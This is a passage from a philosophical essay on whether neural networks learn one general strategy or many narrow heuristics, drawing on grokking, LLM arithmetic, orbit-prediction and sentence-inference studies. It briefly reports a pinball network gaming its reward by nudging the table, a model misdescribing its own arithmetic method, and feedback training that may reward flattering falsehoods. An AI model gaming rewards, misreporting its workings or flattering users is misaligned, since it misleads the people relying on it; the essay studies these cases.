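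This network received the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols. Nothing about the symbol for 50 showed that it was one more than 49, so at the start of training the network had no nearby sums to copy from. As Freeborn points out in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, on a 12-hour clock both 10 + 5 and 1 + 2 give 3, although the pairs look nothing alike. The network soon got all its training pairs right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

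Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the network gets its answers. It starts by turning each number into angles. For a whole number $k$, which they call a frequency, the number $n$ becomes the angle

$$\theta_n = \frac{2\pi k n}{113}$$

With $k = 1$, this is the position of hour $n$ on the clock face. With a larger $k$, each hour takes us $k$ times as far round. Either way, we can add two numbers by adding their angles, and we don't need to subtract 113 separately because a complete turn brings us back to where we started.

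What the network actually computes with are the sines and cosines of these angles. Its attention and MLP layers combine them in approximate agreement with two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b+\cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

The last step gives every possible answer $c$ a score, which is highest when the angle of $c$ matches the combined angle:

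$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)=\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)\cos\theta_c+\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)\sin\theta_c$$

Take 100 + 50 with $k = 14$. If we leave out complete turns, the angle of 100 is 44/113 of a circle, or about 140.2°, and the angle of 50 is 22/113 of a circle, or about 70.1°. The identities give

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=(-0.7680)(0.3406)-(0.6404)(0.9402)\approx-0.864$$

$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)=(0.6404)(0.3406)+(-0.7680)(0.9402)\approx-0.504$$

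These are the cosine and sine of about 210.3°, which is 66/113 of a circle and the angle of 37. So 37 gets the highest possible score, 1. But 29 and 45 get 0.998, because at this frequency their angles are only 1/113 of a circle away. The network handles such near misses by adding up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 37 scores 5, and 29 and 45 score only about 1.4.

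The calculation is the same for every pair, so it is a good candidate for a causal common factor. Strictly speaking, there are five such factors, one for each frequency. Of the 512 units in the MLP layer, 433 respond mainly to a single frequency, including 44 that respond mainly to $k = 14$. But each group of units takes part in all 12,769 sums, so the units are divided by frequency and not by input. Other networks can learn a different algorithm for the same sums, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes, so the result applies to this network and others like it.

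### Removing the frequencies

Any correct account of addition would predict the network's right answers, so those answers alone can't show which method the network uses. Nanda and colleagues therefore tested their account by removing parts of the network's computation and measuring the effect on the loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. A network that gave equal probability to each of 113 answers would have a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73.

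The account implies that only ten directions in the MLP activations matter, one sine and one cosine for each of the five frequencies.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the final scores | 0.00000007 |

The network did worse than an even guess when the ten directions were removed from its activations, and slightly better than it did originally when only those directions were kept. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores also raised the loss considerably, whereas removing any other frequency did no harm.

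This is stronger evidence than most experiments that only break something, because the researchers also discarded nearly everything their account didn't mention, and the network still worked. If it had also relied on a list of memorised sums, they should have discarded that list too. A more demanding test would turn each combined angle by the amount that corresponds to one hour. If the account is right, every answer should then be one too high.

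Nanda and colleagues used the same methods to trace how the procedure developed. They trained the network with weight decay, a rule that shrinks all the weights a little at every step, so that large weights last only if they help to reduce the error. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training pairs and made no use of the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000, it built up the procedure with angles, but its results on new pairs hardly improved. They improved suddenly only when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers. So for a long time the network failed on new pairs even though it contained much of a mechanism that could serve every pair. Performance on new inputs, good or bad, doesn't prove whether a network has a shared mechanism.

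During those 8,000 passes, either of two mechanisms could account for a correct answer to a training pair. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that only two kinds of mechanism matter for this task, a memorising one and a general one. Nanda and colleagues could tell them apart by removing the five frequencies and checking the training pairs. Removing the frequencies made little difference early in training but a great deal later, so the network had come to depend on the angles even for sums it had once memorised. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that in a network like the one they described, there is no fact about which of two beliefs produced an answer, but in Nanda's network researchers can at least measure how much each of two mechanisms contributes.

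A recent result on multiplication shows how easily researchers might overlook a shared procedure. In earlier analyses, networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to need every frequency, which suggested a less orderly method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes that impression to looking for the frequencies that suit addition. The paper analyses a transformer that multiplies modulo 113 and finds that a few frequencies of another kind are enough. The network uses discrete logarithms to turn multiplication into addition.

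On a clock with seven hours, for example, the powers of 3, from the first to the sixth, are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, we note that they are the second and third powers, add 2 and 3, and look up the fifth power, which is 5. This is correct, since 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5. A network that did this modulo 113 could use one procedure for 12,544 pairs. It would need a different method for the remaining 225 pairs, which contain a zero, because no power of a nonzero number is zero modulo 113.

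### Rules of thumb for 226 − 68

A network that only adds can devote all its weights to addition, but language models learn arithmetic from texts that are mostly about other things, and their methods look less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models with prompts such as "226 − 68 =", using numbers from 0 to 300. In their main model, Llama3-8B, they looked for the MLP units that most affected the answer. About 200 in each of the 16 middle and late layers, or 3,200 for each type of problem, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

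Many of these units respond to a simple pattern in the problem and raise the scores of answers that fit it. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits, or a problem in which both numbers are the same. Each unit contributes only a little, but a few patterns can be enough to pick out one answer. Suppose a second unit raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers that have a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Between 150 and 180, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and of these only 158 has that remainder.

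Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". To test it, they switched off all the units for one heuristic. Accuracy on problems that fit the heuristic's pattern fell by an average of 29%, from a starting point of 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The drop was only partial because other heuristics still supported the right answer. The researchers also switched off units from several heuristics at once, choosing ones that should apply to a particular problem. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of units from heuristics that should not apply.

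There is therefore good evidence that these patterns affect the answers, but it is less clear that they are the right way to divide up what the model does. Nikankin and colleagues drew up the types of heuristic by looking at the units, then matched 91% of the important units to at least one type. A match required only that 60% of the problems a unit contributed to most fit the pattern. With so many ranges, remainders and digit patterns to choose from, some matches may be approximate descriptions of units that do something else. The researchers acknowledge that people chose the categories. The multiplication result is a reason to take this concern seriously, because that network also seemed disorderly until someone described it in suitable terms.

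Some parts of the process also serve every problem. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which can copy information from one position in the text to another. In Llama3-8B, one head copies the first number to the position where the answer appears, another copies the operation sign, and a third copies the second number. The narrow rules therefore work on information copied by the same heads.

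The four models date from 2021 to 2024. They answered in a single step and processed each number up to at least 500 as a single symbol. Nikankin and colleagues point out that models that process numbers digit by digit might work differently. A newer model that writes out its working might also follow the ordinary school method across several lines of text, even if it used narrow rules to produce each digit.

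A rule that covers few sums can still be useful in many contexts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the size of the total and another works out its last digit, though the model describes a different method when asked. The second pathway includes an internal feature that responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely.

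*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the same feature is active in texts that contain no visible sum. In one of them, the model had to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal first appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. In another, the model had to predict when an astronomical observation ended. The feature covers only one entry in the table of single-digit additions, 6 + 9, but it does so across very different subjects. A memorised list of texts and their continuations would not have produced this, because nothing in the list would connect a journal's volume number to the end of an observation.

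### Orbits without Newton's law

Newton's law of gravitation is a clear example of one rule that serves many cases. It gives the force between any planet and its sun from their masses, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and the distance $r$ between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits had learned this law. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different simulated solar system. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

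The researchers then fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it a little more on new tasks. In one test they gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and it predicted the other forces badly. In another they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems, then used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. It found Newton's law every time for a comparison system that worked directly from the true masses and positions.

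Vafa and colleagues say that the model extrapolates as if it had built a different law for each sample. There is good evidence that it didn't apply Newton's law, but the formulas are weaker evidence that it applied five other laws. One formula makes the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. This expression stays between about 0.54 and 1 for any mass and doesn't depend on distance, whereas under Newton's law doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. A program that searches for formulas will return one even when the data follow no law, so five strange formulas need not correspond to five rules inside the model.

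In another test, which did not require finding a formula, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 100 small sets of examples in which the right output depended only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A model that relied on those quantities should give similar outputs for orbits where they are similar, but this one often did not, and it often gave similar outputs for orbits where they differed. This is evidence that the model does not rely on Newtonian quantities in new tasks. It does not show whether the model has some other procedure that it uses for every orbit.

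Kepler's account of the planets gives a procedure of that kind. He described orbits as ellipses without a law of force, so a network could predict the next position by fitting an ellipse to the earlier ones. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained smaller networks on single planets and varied how many earlier positions the network could use. They checked how well a linear formula recovered certain quantities from the activations. The scores below show the share of variation in each quantity that the formula accounted for.

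| Positions the network could use | Size and shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the first network works like Kepler and the second like Newton. Such scores don't show that the network uses the information. The set-up also partly explains the second result. A planet's last two positions show where it would go if it kept moving in a straight line at constant speed, and the force determines how far it departs from that line. A network that predicts well from two positions therefore almost has to have something close to the force in its activations.

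We can't infer from these networks what Vafa and colleagues' model was doing, because Liu and colleagues trained them differently. Liu and colleagues attribute the earlier model's failure partly to its receiving positions as thousands of separate symbols with no built-in order. But their results show that a network's failure to learn Newton's law isn't in itself evidence that it uses many narrow rules. The network may have one strategy that covers all its inputs but that the researchers weren't testing for.

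Vafa and colleagues found something similar with Othello. When they fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, the reconstructed boards were often wrong but allowed the same next moves as the true boards. The models seemed to group positions by which moves were legal. This grouping could still be a strategy shared across many positions, although it doesn't fully represent the board.

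### Fifty narrow rules

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, suggests that the intermediate outcome is the usual one. He says a system has "systematic understanding" of a property when it contains a model that captures real regularities, has a stable connection to what it models, and supports reliable predictions. Following Dennett, he counts a regularity as real only if describing it compresses the data. A system that only memorises has no such understanding, and systems that compress have it to different degrees. His Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that deep networks often understand in this sense, but through many pieces that each work locally, with little to unify them.

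In his paper on unification, Freeborn explains why patchworks of different methods should be common. A large network can fit its training data in a great many ways, most of them patchworks. Training makes small adjustments, so it tends to find solutions that work locally before general ones. Once a patchwork gets the training examples right, there is little pressure to replace it. A network will usually unify its methods only if something favours simpler solutions and the subject has a simple structure. Freeborn also cites a 2026 proposal by Beckmann and Queloz that language models rely on "parallel, heterogeneous mechanisms", which handle different tasks in different ways.

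The modular-addition network fits this explanation well. Addition on a clock has a simple structure, and the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained without weight decay or a similar pressure continued to do badly on new pairs. Other pressures may also work. With enough training pairs, the network generalised without a delay. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes design changes that leave a network less freedom to memorise, and these also made it generalise sooner.

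The explanation is less complete for language models. Ordinary addition also has a simple structure, and developers commonly use weight decay to train these models. Yet Nikankin and colleagues followed one such model, Pythia-6.9B, through most of its training and found that the heuristics built up gradually, with no sign of a general method replacing them. Perhaps sums are too small a part of what a language model learns for the pressure to have much effect. To predict which networks will unify, Freeborn would need to specify how much pressure is enough.

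If a network does use fifty narrow rules, the causal-structure view gives good reason to count each of them as a real strategy. Davies's condition allows a common factor to serve only some of the inputs, and those can still be numerous. With numbers from 0 to 300, there are 4,216 subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, which is more than the number of sums on which Nanda and colleagues trained their network. A unit that served all of them would do much more than an entry in a look-up table. The fewer inputs a rule covers, the more it resembles an entry, and a rule for only one input is an entry. There seems to be no natural dividing line between strategies and entries.

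How the rules combine also matters. Each of the fifty verb rules covers its own share of the inputs, so we can say which rule produced a particular answer, but the arithmetic heuristics overlap, and several contribute to each answer. It would be misleading to say that the model answered 158 because it used the rule about results between 150 and 180. That rule contributed, but the model might have given the same answer without it. We could treat the whole combination as a single strategy that scores possible answers by how many patterns they fit. This is accurate, but we would have to list the patterns before we could learn much from it about which sums the model gets wrong.

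On the pattern view, the number of strategies can depend on how much behaviour we want to describe. Suppose that a network judges sentence pairs and answers "follows" about half the time. The general overlap rule predicts 95% of its answers, fifty separate rules predict 99%, and each rule takes 100 bits to state. With the earlier formula for the bits needed to specify exceptions, the total lengths are roughly as follows.

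| Answers in the record | Bits with the general rule | Bits with fifty rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 5,800 |
| 100,000 | 28,700 | 13,100 |

The general rule is the shorter description of the first record, but the fifty rules are shorter for the second. Dennett could accept both as real patterns in the same behaviour. But a researcher who asks whether the network has one strategy or fifty probably wants an answer that doesn't change when she collects more data. Such an answer is possible on the causal-structure view, because there the answer depends on the network's mechanisms and not on the length of the record.

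On the content view, each narrow rule could carry a narrow content, such as that sentences with "paid" agree when they share their words. A network could then be wrong about both "paid" and "thanked" without holding a general assumption that causes both errors. Freeborn borrows a term for this from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory "monstrous" if evidence for one part of it does not support the others. If a network's rules are separate in this way, a researcher who finds that it misjudges sentences with "paid" has no reason from the mechanism alone to expect the same error with "thanked". Retraining the network to handle "paid" correctly may also leave the other forty-nine rules unchanged.

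## Whether a learned strategy can be false or unreliable

A network may misjudge sentences with "paid" because it has a narrow rule for that verb or a general rule about shared words. Either way, we would naturally call its strategy wrong. The argument from generality and error depends on this, since one of its premises is that a strategy can be wrong about the world. But a network can give a bad or unexpected answer without having a bad strategy.

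### Misdescription, malfunction, unreliability and falsehood

A network's strategy can seem false because a theorist has misdescribed it. The researchers who trained Othello-GPT looked for states that represented each square of the board as black, white or empty. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, reports that Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found that the model instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. The players take turns, so the state for a black disc changes from one move to the next even if the disc stays black. Someone who took the state for "mine" to mean "black" would find it wrong on every second move, even though the model was keeping track of the board correctly.

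A network can also malfunction. Suppose a memory fault changes the constant in the hand-built overlap network from 0.5 to −0.5. The total is then negative even when no word is missing, so the network answers "does not follow" to everything. These answers don't count against the overlap rule, because the network has stopped using it. To call this a malfunction rather than a new strategy, we have to know what the constant should be, and here we can ask the person who built the network.

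If the network is working normally and we have described it correctly, the fault may be an unreliable procedure. A procedure such as the word-by-word check is no more true or false than a recipe. But it can be reliable, meaning that it usually gives the right answer, and how reliable it is depends on the inputs. Let $D$ be a collection of sentence pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. The reliability of the overlap rule on $D$ is

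$$r(D) = \frac{\text{number of pairs in } D \text{ whose hypothesis follows}}{\text{number of pairs in } D}$$

McCoy and colleagues trained their networks on MNLI, which has 392,702 labelled sentence pairs. Of these, 2,158 support the overlap rule and 261 contradict it, so the rule is about 89% reliable there. They then built a test set on which the same rule is exactly 50% reliable.

An assumption, by contrast, is true or false. The assumption that a hypothesis follows whenever all its words occur in the premise is false, and one counterexample is enough to make it false.

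A strategy's reliability doesn't depend only on whether its assumptions are true. A carpenter who treats the earth as flat is assuming something false but still has a reliable way of building sheds. Someone who answers questions by tossing a coin has an unreliable method, but she may know that the coin has nothing to do with the answers, and so assume nothing false.

The argument for a cognitive relation therefore needs more than unreliability to show that the network has a state with content. A mousetrap can be unreliable without having states about mice. To call it unreliable, we only need to know what people use it for and how often it fails. If the overlap procedure is unreliable, we can say that the network relies on a poor cue, and the causal-structure view requires nothing more. To say that the network assumes something false, we have to find a state in it that can be true or false.

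### Testing the overlap rule

McCoy and colleagues built their test set, HANS, from sentence templates. One template pairs the premise "The [noun 1] [verb] the [noun 2]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb] the [noun 1]". They wrote five templates where the overlap rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and filled in each template 1,000 times. They did the same for two narrower rules, one for hypotheses that are an unbroken stretch of the premise and one for hypotheses that are a complete grammatical unit within it.

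They also tried to rule out other explanations of failure. They chose words so that any noun could plausibly go with any verb, since a network might reject "The book read the student" just because books don't read. They used only verbs that occurred at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant kinds of sentence, so that the networks would not fail because the verbs were unfamiliar.

The four networks they tested gave these results on the pairs for the overlap rule, where guessing would score 50%.

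| Network | How it treats a sentence | Accuracy on ordinary MNLI test pairs | Accuracy where the rule is right | Accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | As words without an order | 72% | 99% | 1% |
| ESIM | As a sequence of words | 77% | 98% | 1% |
| SPINN | As a grammatical tree | 67% | 96% | 2% |
| BERT | As a transformer, with earlier training on a large amount of text | 84% | 95% | 16% |

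These low scores probably weren't malfunctions, since the same networks did well on ordinary pairs. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to the training data, BERT's accuracy on the test pairs rose to about 100%. BERT probably had the necessary grammar before that, since other work had shown that it could make a verb agree with its subject, which requires some ability to tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that MNLI had not made clear how this information bears on whether one sentence follows from another.

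However, BERT's result may be partly due to the overlap rule misdescribing its strategy. Under that rule, the answer is "follows" for all 10,000 pairs. DA gave that answer 99% of the time, but BERT gave it only about 90% of the time. BERT scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, but 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with the hypothesis "The actor saw the doctor". It also wrongly rejected 23% of the pairs with "and" whose hypothesis does follow. So the word "and" seems to have affected its answers in a way that the overlap rule leaves out.

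These results are from 2019 and don't indicate how current language models would do on the same pairs. The orbit model that Vafa and colleagues studied in 2025 shows that newer networks can also succeed in training without learning the intended rule.

### Horses, aeroplanes and pinball

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found similar shortcuts in systems that classify pictures. Their method divides a system's score for an answer among the picture's pixels. A map of these shares indicates which parts of the picture mattered.

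They applied it to two systems trained on the same collection of 9,963 photographs. For some pictures of horses, one system relied mostly on the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Removing the tag made the system much less likely to answer "horse", and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

This system was an older kind of classifier, not a neural network. The neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues compared it with relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly changed its answer. But the network had a shortcut for aeroplanes. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers padded the edges of the others. The padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and the network learned to use it. When the researchers padded the pictures differently, the network's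 answers changed considerably.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a neural network that had learned to play a pinball video game. The network moved the ball close to a high-scoring switch without using the flippers, then nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch. This let it score indefinitely without triggering the game's penalty for tilting the table. A player who did this on a real machine would soon lose the ball.

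It seems obvious that the picture classifier was wrong about the Ferrari, but less obvious that the pinball network was wrong about anything, since it did very well at the game it was trained on. We might say that it falsely assumed that nudging is a good way to play pinball, or correctly assumed that nudging is a good way to score in that game.

### What the answer "follows" is about

The same difficulty arises with Clever Hans, an early twentieth-century horse that seemed to do arithmetic. When someone asked him for 7 × 2, he tapped his hoof 14 times. He was responding to unintentional cues from the people around him, and according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he couldn't answer without seeing a human face. If a misleading expression had made him stop after 12 taps, the spectators would have concluded that he was wrong about 7 × 2. But if his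 mental states were only about faces, he had no belief about 7 × 2 that could be wrong.

Similarly, the overlap rule is false of English but does much better in the training data, and whether the network is wrong depends on what its states represent. Suppose a network has a state $V$ that is active whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, and that makes the network answer "follows". $V$ is active for the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The network has misrepresented this pair if $V$ means that the hypothesis follows, but has represented it correctly if $V$ means only that every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise.

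More answers of the same kind won't decide between these interpretations, as with the earlier question about the network's aims. Theories of content rely on other facts, and they conflict in this case.

| Theory | What determines the meaning of $V$ | What $V$ means | Is the network wrong about this pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | What reliably activates $V$ | The words are shared | No |
| Teleological, based on detection | What training selected $V$ to respond to | The words are shared | No |
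| Teleological, based on success | What made it useful in training to answer "follows" when $V$ was active | The hypothesis follows | Yes |
| Use-based | What the rest of the system does with $V$ | It depends on the system | Only in some systems |

On a simple causal theory, $V$ means that the words are shared because shared words always activate it. The problem with this theory is that a state can hardly ever be wrong. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate Fodor's version of this problem using a state that dogs normally activate but that a horse in poor light can also activate. If a state means whatever activates it, this one means "dog or horse in poor light", so it is still correct when the horse activates it.

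Fodor's solution was that some causes of a thought depend on others. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, a painted mule can make someone think of a zebra only because zebras do, so the thought is about zebras. This doesn't help to show that the overlap network is wrong, because shared words make $V$ respond both to the pair about the actor and the judge and to pairs whose hypothesis does follow, and neither response depends on the other.

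Dretske's early theory, which requires certainty, gives the same result. On this theory, a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state, its probability is 1. For the overlap pairs in MNLI,

$$P(\text{words shared} \mid V) = 1, \qquad P(\text{hypothesis follows} \mid V) = \frac{2158}{2419} \approx 0.89$$

so $V$ carries the information that the words are shared but not that the hypothesis follows. Some philosophers require only that a state make something more probable. $V$ then carries both kinds of information, and we need another way to decide which one it represents.

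### What training selected the state for

According to teleological theories, what a state represents depends on what the state is for. In the usual example, a toad has a state that makes it snap at flies, and natural selection preserved this state because it helped toads eat. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes Fodor's objection that this doesn't give the state a definite content. If all flies, and only flies, are small, dark flying things, the history of selection is the same whether the state is for detecting flies or for detecting small, dark flying things.

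The overlap network doesn't present the same problem, because the hypothesis didn't follow in 261 of the 2,419 overlap pairs in its training data. In the simplified network, $V$ was active for all 2,419 pairs. Whenever the network answered "follows" for one of the 261, the training algorithm adjusted the weights slightly against that answer. So the connection from $V$ to "follows" survived because the hypothesis usually followed when $V$ was active, and shared words were useful only for that reason.

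This suggests that $V$ means that the hypothesis follows, and Dretske's later theory supports this conclusion. As Grzankowski explains the theory, a state represents something if the system has come to use that state to produce an action because the state indicates that thing. In his example, a creature is rewarded with fruit for reaching up, and it comes to reach up when a state that indicates fruit is active.

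According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the philosopher Karen Neander holds instead that a perceptual state represents the features it has the function of responding to, so the toad's state represents small, dark, moving things. By the same reasoning, $V$ represents shared words, because training selected the network's detector to respond to them. Neander and Dretske could agree about every step of the training and still disagree about whether the network is wrong.

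The success-based theory also implies, surprisingly, that a cleaner training set would make it less clear that the network could be wrong. If researchers removed the 261 exceptions from MNLI, nothing in the training would distinguish a state for detecting shared words from a state for detecting that a hypothesis follows. A child who has seen only white swans can still be wrong to assume that all swans are white, because the child can recognise a swan by its shape, whatever its colour. The overlap network, however, has no way of recognising that a hypothesis follows except by the shared words. This suggests that when we ask whether a system can be wrong, we should also consider what else it can do.

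### What the rest of the system does with the state

Landau and Keren argue that the content of a state depends partly on the later parts of the system that use it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) discusses a related family of theories. In these theories, an internal structure represents something only if it resembles that thing and the system uses the resemblance to succeed at a task. For example, a rat's brain cells can represent places because connections among the cells match distances among the places, and the rat may use this match to plan a route.

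Williams warns that a match alone shows little, because almost any structure matches many others. A state may also match one thing only because it matches another, and the second match explains the system's success. $V$, for example, matches whether one sentence follows from the other only because it matches whether they share words. It is perfectly accurate if the network's task is to find shared words, but sometimes wrong if the task is to decide what follows. A network that only sorts sentence pairs doesn't do enough with $V$ for us to tell which task it has, unless we count its trainers' purposes.

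Suppose a larger system, such as a chatbot, has the same state. It reads that the judge paid the actor €500, and $V$ leads it to accept that the actor paid the judge. It then concludes that the judge is €500 richer and advises the judge to declare the income. These conclusions would be reasonable if the actor had paid the judge, but shared words alone would not justify them. So on a use-based theory the chatbot is wrong about who paid, although the same state in a simple sorting network might not be wrong about anything.

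This result seems plausible, and it fits the earlier conclusion that a thermostat may differ only in degree from a system with real assumptions. But use-based theories have their own problem with error, because a theory that counted all of a system's uses would also count the mistaken ones. These theories still need a criterion for which uses count, and the conditions on task success that Williams describes are an attempt to provide one.

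### "Always" and "usually"

Even if $V$ means that the hypothesis follows, the network may not have a false assumption about shared words in general. Someone who predicts rain whenever she sees dark clouds will sometimes be wrong, but she may assume only that dark clouds usually bring rain, which may be true.

In fact, training probably favours "usually" over "always". Imagine a network that can detect only whether all the words are shared, and that gives the answer "follows" a probability $p$ whenever they are. If we measure loss as in the modular-addition experiment, its average loss on the overlap pairs in MNLI is about

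$$L(p) = -0.89\ln p - 0.11\ln(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest when $p$ is 0.89, the actual share of such pairs whose hypothesis follows. It is then about 0.35, compared with 0.52 if $p$ is 0.99, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. So training pushes this network towards the correct figure for MNLI. But if the network has to give a single answer to each pair, it will still answer "follows" every time, because that is the more likely answer. Its answers on HANS will be the same as those of a network that assumes such hypotheses always follow.

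So errors on HANS alone don't show that a network has the false assumption that McCoy and colleagues describe. It might have a true assumption about the kind of sentence pairs in MNLI and be tested on pairs of another kind. We could still say that the network wrongly assumes new pairs will be like the old ones, but it would give the same answers if it had no state about new pairs and just kept using its procedure. In that case, the procedure would be unreliable on the new pairs, but the network would have no false assumption about them.

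A further experiment by McCoy and colleagues shows how closely such procedures can follow the training data. They added most of the HANS templates to BERT's training but left some out. In one version, all the added passive sentences had hypotheses that followed from them, and BERT scored 0% on passives whose hypotheses didn't follow. In another, the added passives all had hypotheses that didn't follow, and BERT scored 0% on passives whose hypotheses did. The two copies of BERT gave opposite answers about passives, and each copy's answers fitted the examples added to its training.

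### Whether the standard comes from the designers

A defender of the convenience view can say that these theories make the problem look harder than it is. The researchers call the overlap rule a mistake because they wanted a network that could tell whether one sentence follows from another. If they had wanted to find sentences with shared words, they would have called the same network perfect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes Clever Hans behaviour as the use of "unintended cues", which implies that whether a procedure is a shortcut depends on what someone intended. On this view, we can explain everything the network does without assuming that it has a standard of its own.

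Grzankowski accepts something like this for thermostats and ordinary computer programs. The metal strip in a thermostat represents the temperature because an engineer put it there to switch the heating at the right time. But he thinks that if a system learns to use a state because of what the state indicates, the state's content no longer depends only on what a designer meant or how an observer interprets it. He suggests that machine learning could in principle produce such content.

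Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can give a network's weights functions, much as natural selection gives functions to parts of animals. Weights that reduce the loss tend to persist, as do traits that help an animal survive. They acknowledge that training changes weights in a chosen direction, whereas mutations are random, but don't think this matters. One could add that training usually adjusts a single network instead of choosing among many, so "selection" is a loose description. But Landau and Keren point out that on Shea's theory a system can also acquire functions by learning from feedback, which is closer to what happens in training.

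The pinball network is good evidence that what training favours can differ from what designers want. Its designers presumably wanted it to play pinball well, but the training rewarded points, and nudging the table earned many of them. We have to explain the nudging by what the training rewarded, not by what the designers wanted. What the training rewarded would be a fact even if nobody knew about it.

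The convenience theorist can reply that this fact is not yet a standard of correctness. A river carries light pebbles further than heavy ones, but a light pebble that gets stuck hasn't made a mistake. This is a fair reply to the view that any sorting process creates a standard. But training roughly changes how a network responds according to the results of its earlier responses, and a river doesn't do this to pebbles. Teleological theories have to explain, for animals as well as networks, whether this difference is enough to make a response incorrect and not just unlikely to survive more training.

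A more serious difficulty is that training sets a right answer only for the 392,702 labelled pairs in MNLI's training data. An answer about any other pair is right or wrong only if we can extend the standard set by those labels to it. The rule "answer 'follows' whenever the words are shared, except for these 261 pairs" matches every MNLI label for an overlap pair, and under this rule "follows" is the right answer for the pair about the actor and the judge.

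We can reasonably reject that rule because it doesn't explain the labels. People produced them by judging whether one sentence followed from another, which explains the 261 exceptions without listing them. But this explanation depends on the people who wrote the labels, and it leaves open whether the network's standard is what really follows or what those people would say follows. The two can differ. When McCoy and colleagues gave HANS pairs to 95 online workers, the workers averaged 76% accuracy, compared with 97% for three linguists.

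The convenience theorist is right that the standard comes partly from people, but it doesn't belong only to our description of the network. Clever Hans's handler chose the questions and wanted him to learn arithmetic, but the handler didn't decide what Hans learned about faces. Likewise, people chose the labels in MNLI, but once training was over, describing the network differently couldn't change what training had favoured.

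A drawback of this answer is that whether a network is wrong depends on its history. Landau and Keren discuss Donald Davidson's example of Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by accident. According to them, Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content until he started to learn from feedback. A network that got its weights by accident would be in the same position, even if it gave the same answers as BERT. An ordinary copy of a trained network is different. People copy the weights because the network did well in training, so the training still explains why the copy has them.

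The standard that training sets for a language model may not be truth. Early training rewards the model for predicting the next word of a text, so if the text repeats a common misconception, the model succeeds by repeating it too. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that further training on human feedback can give some language models the connections to the world that their states need in order to be about it. It doesn't claim that these models know or understand anything. However, the people who give this feedback may sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a true one. If their ratings reward a flattering falsehood, the model's answer meets the standard set by this training even though it is false.

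## Whether the evidence singles out one strategy

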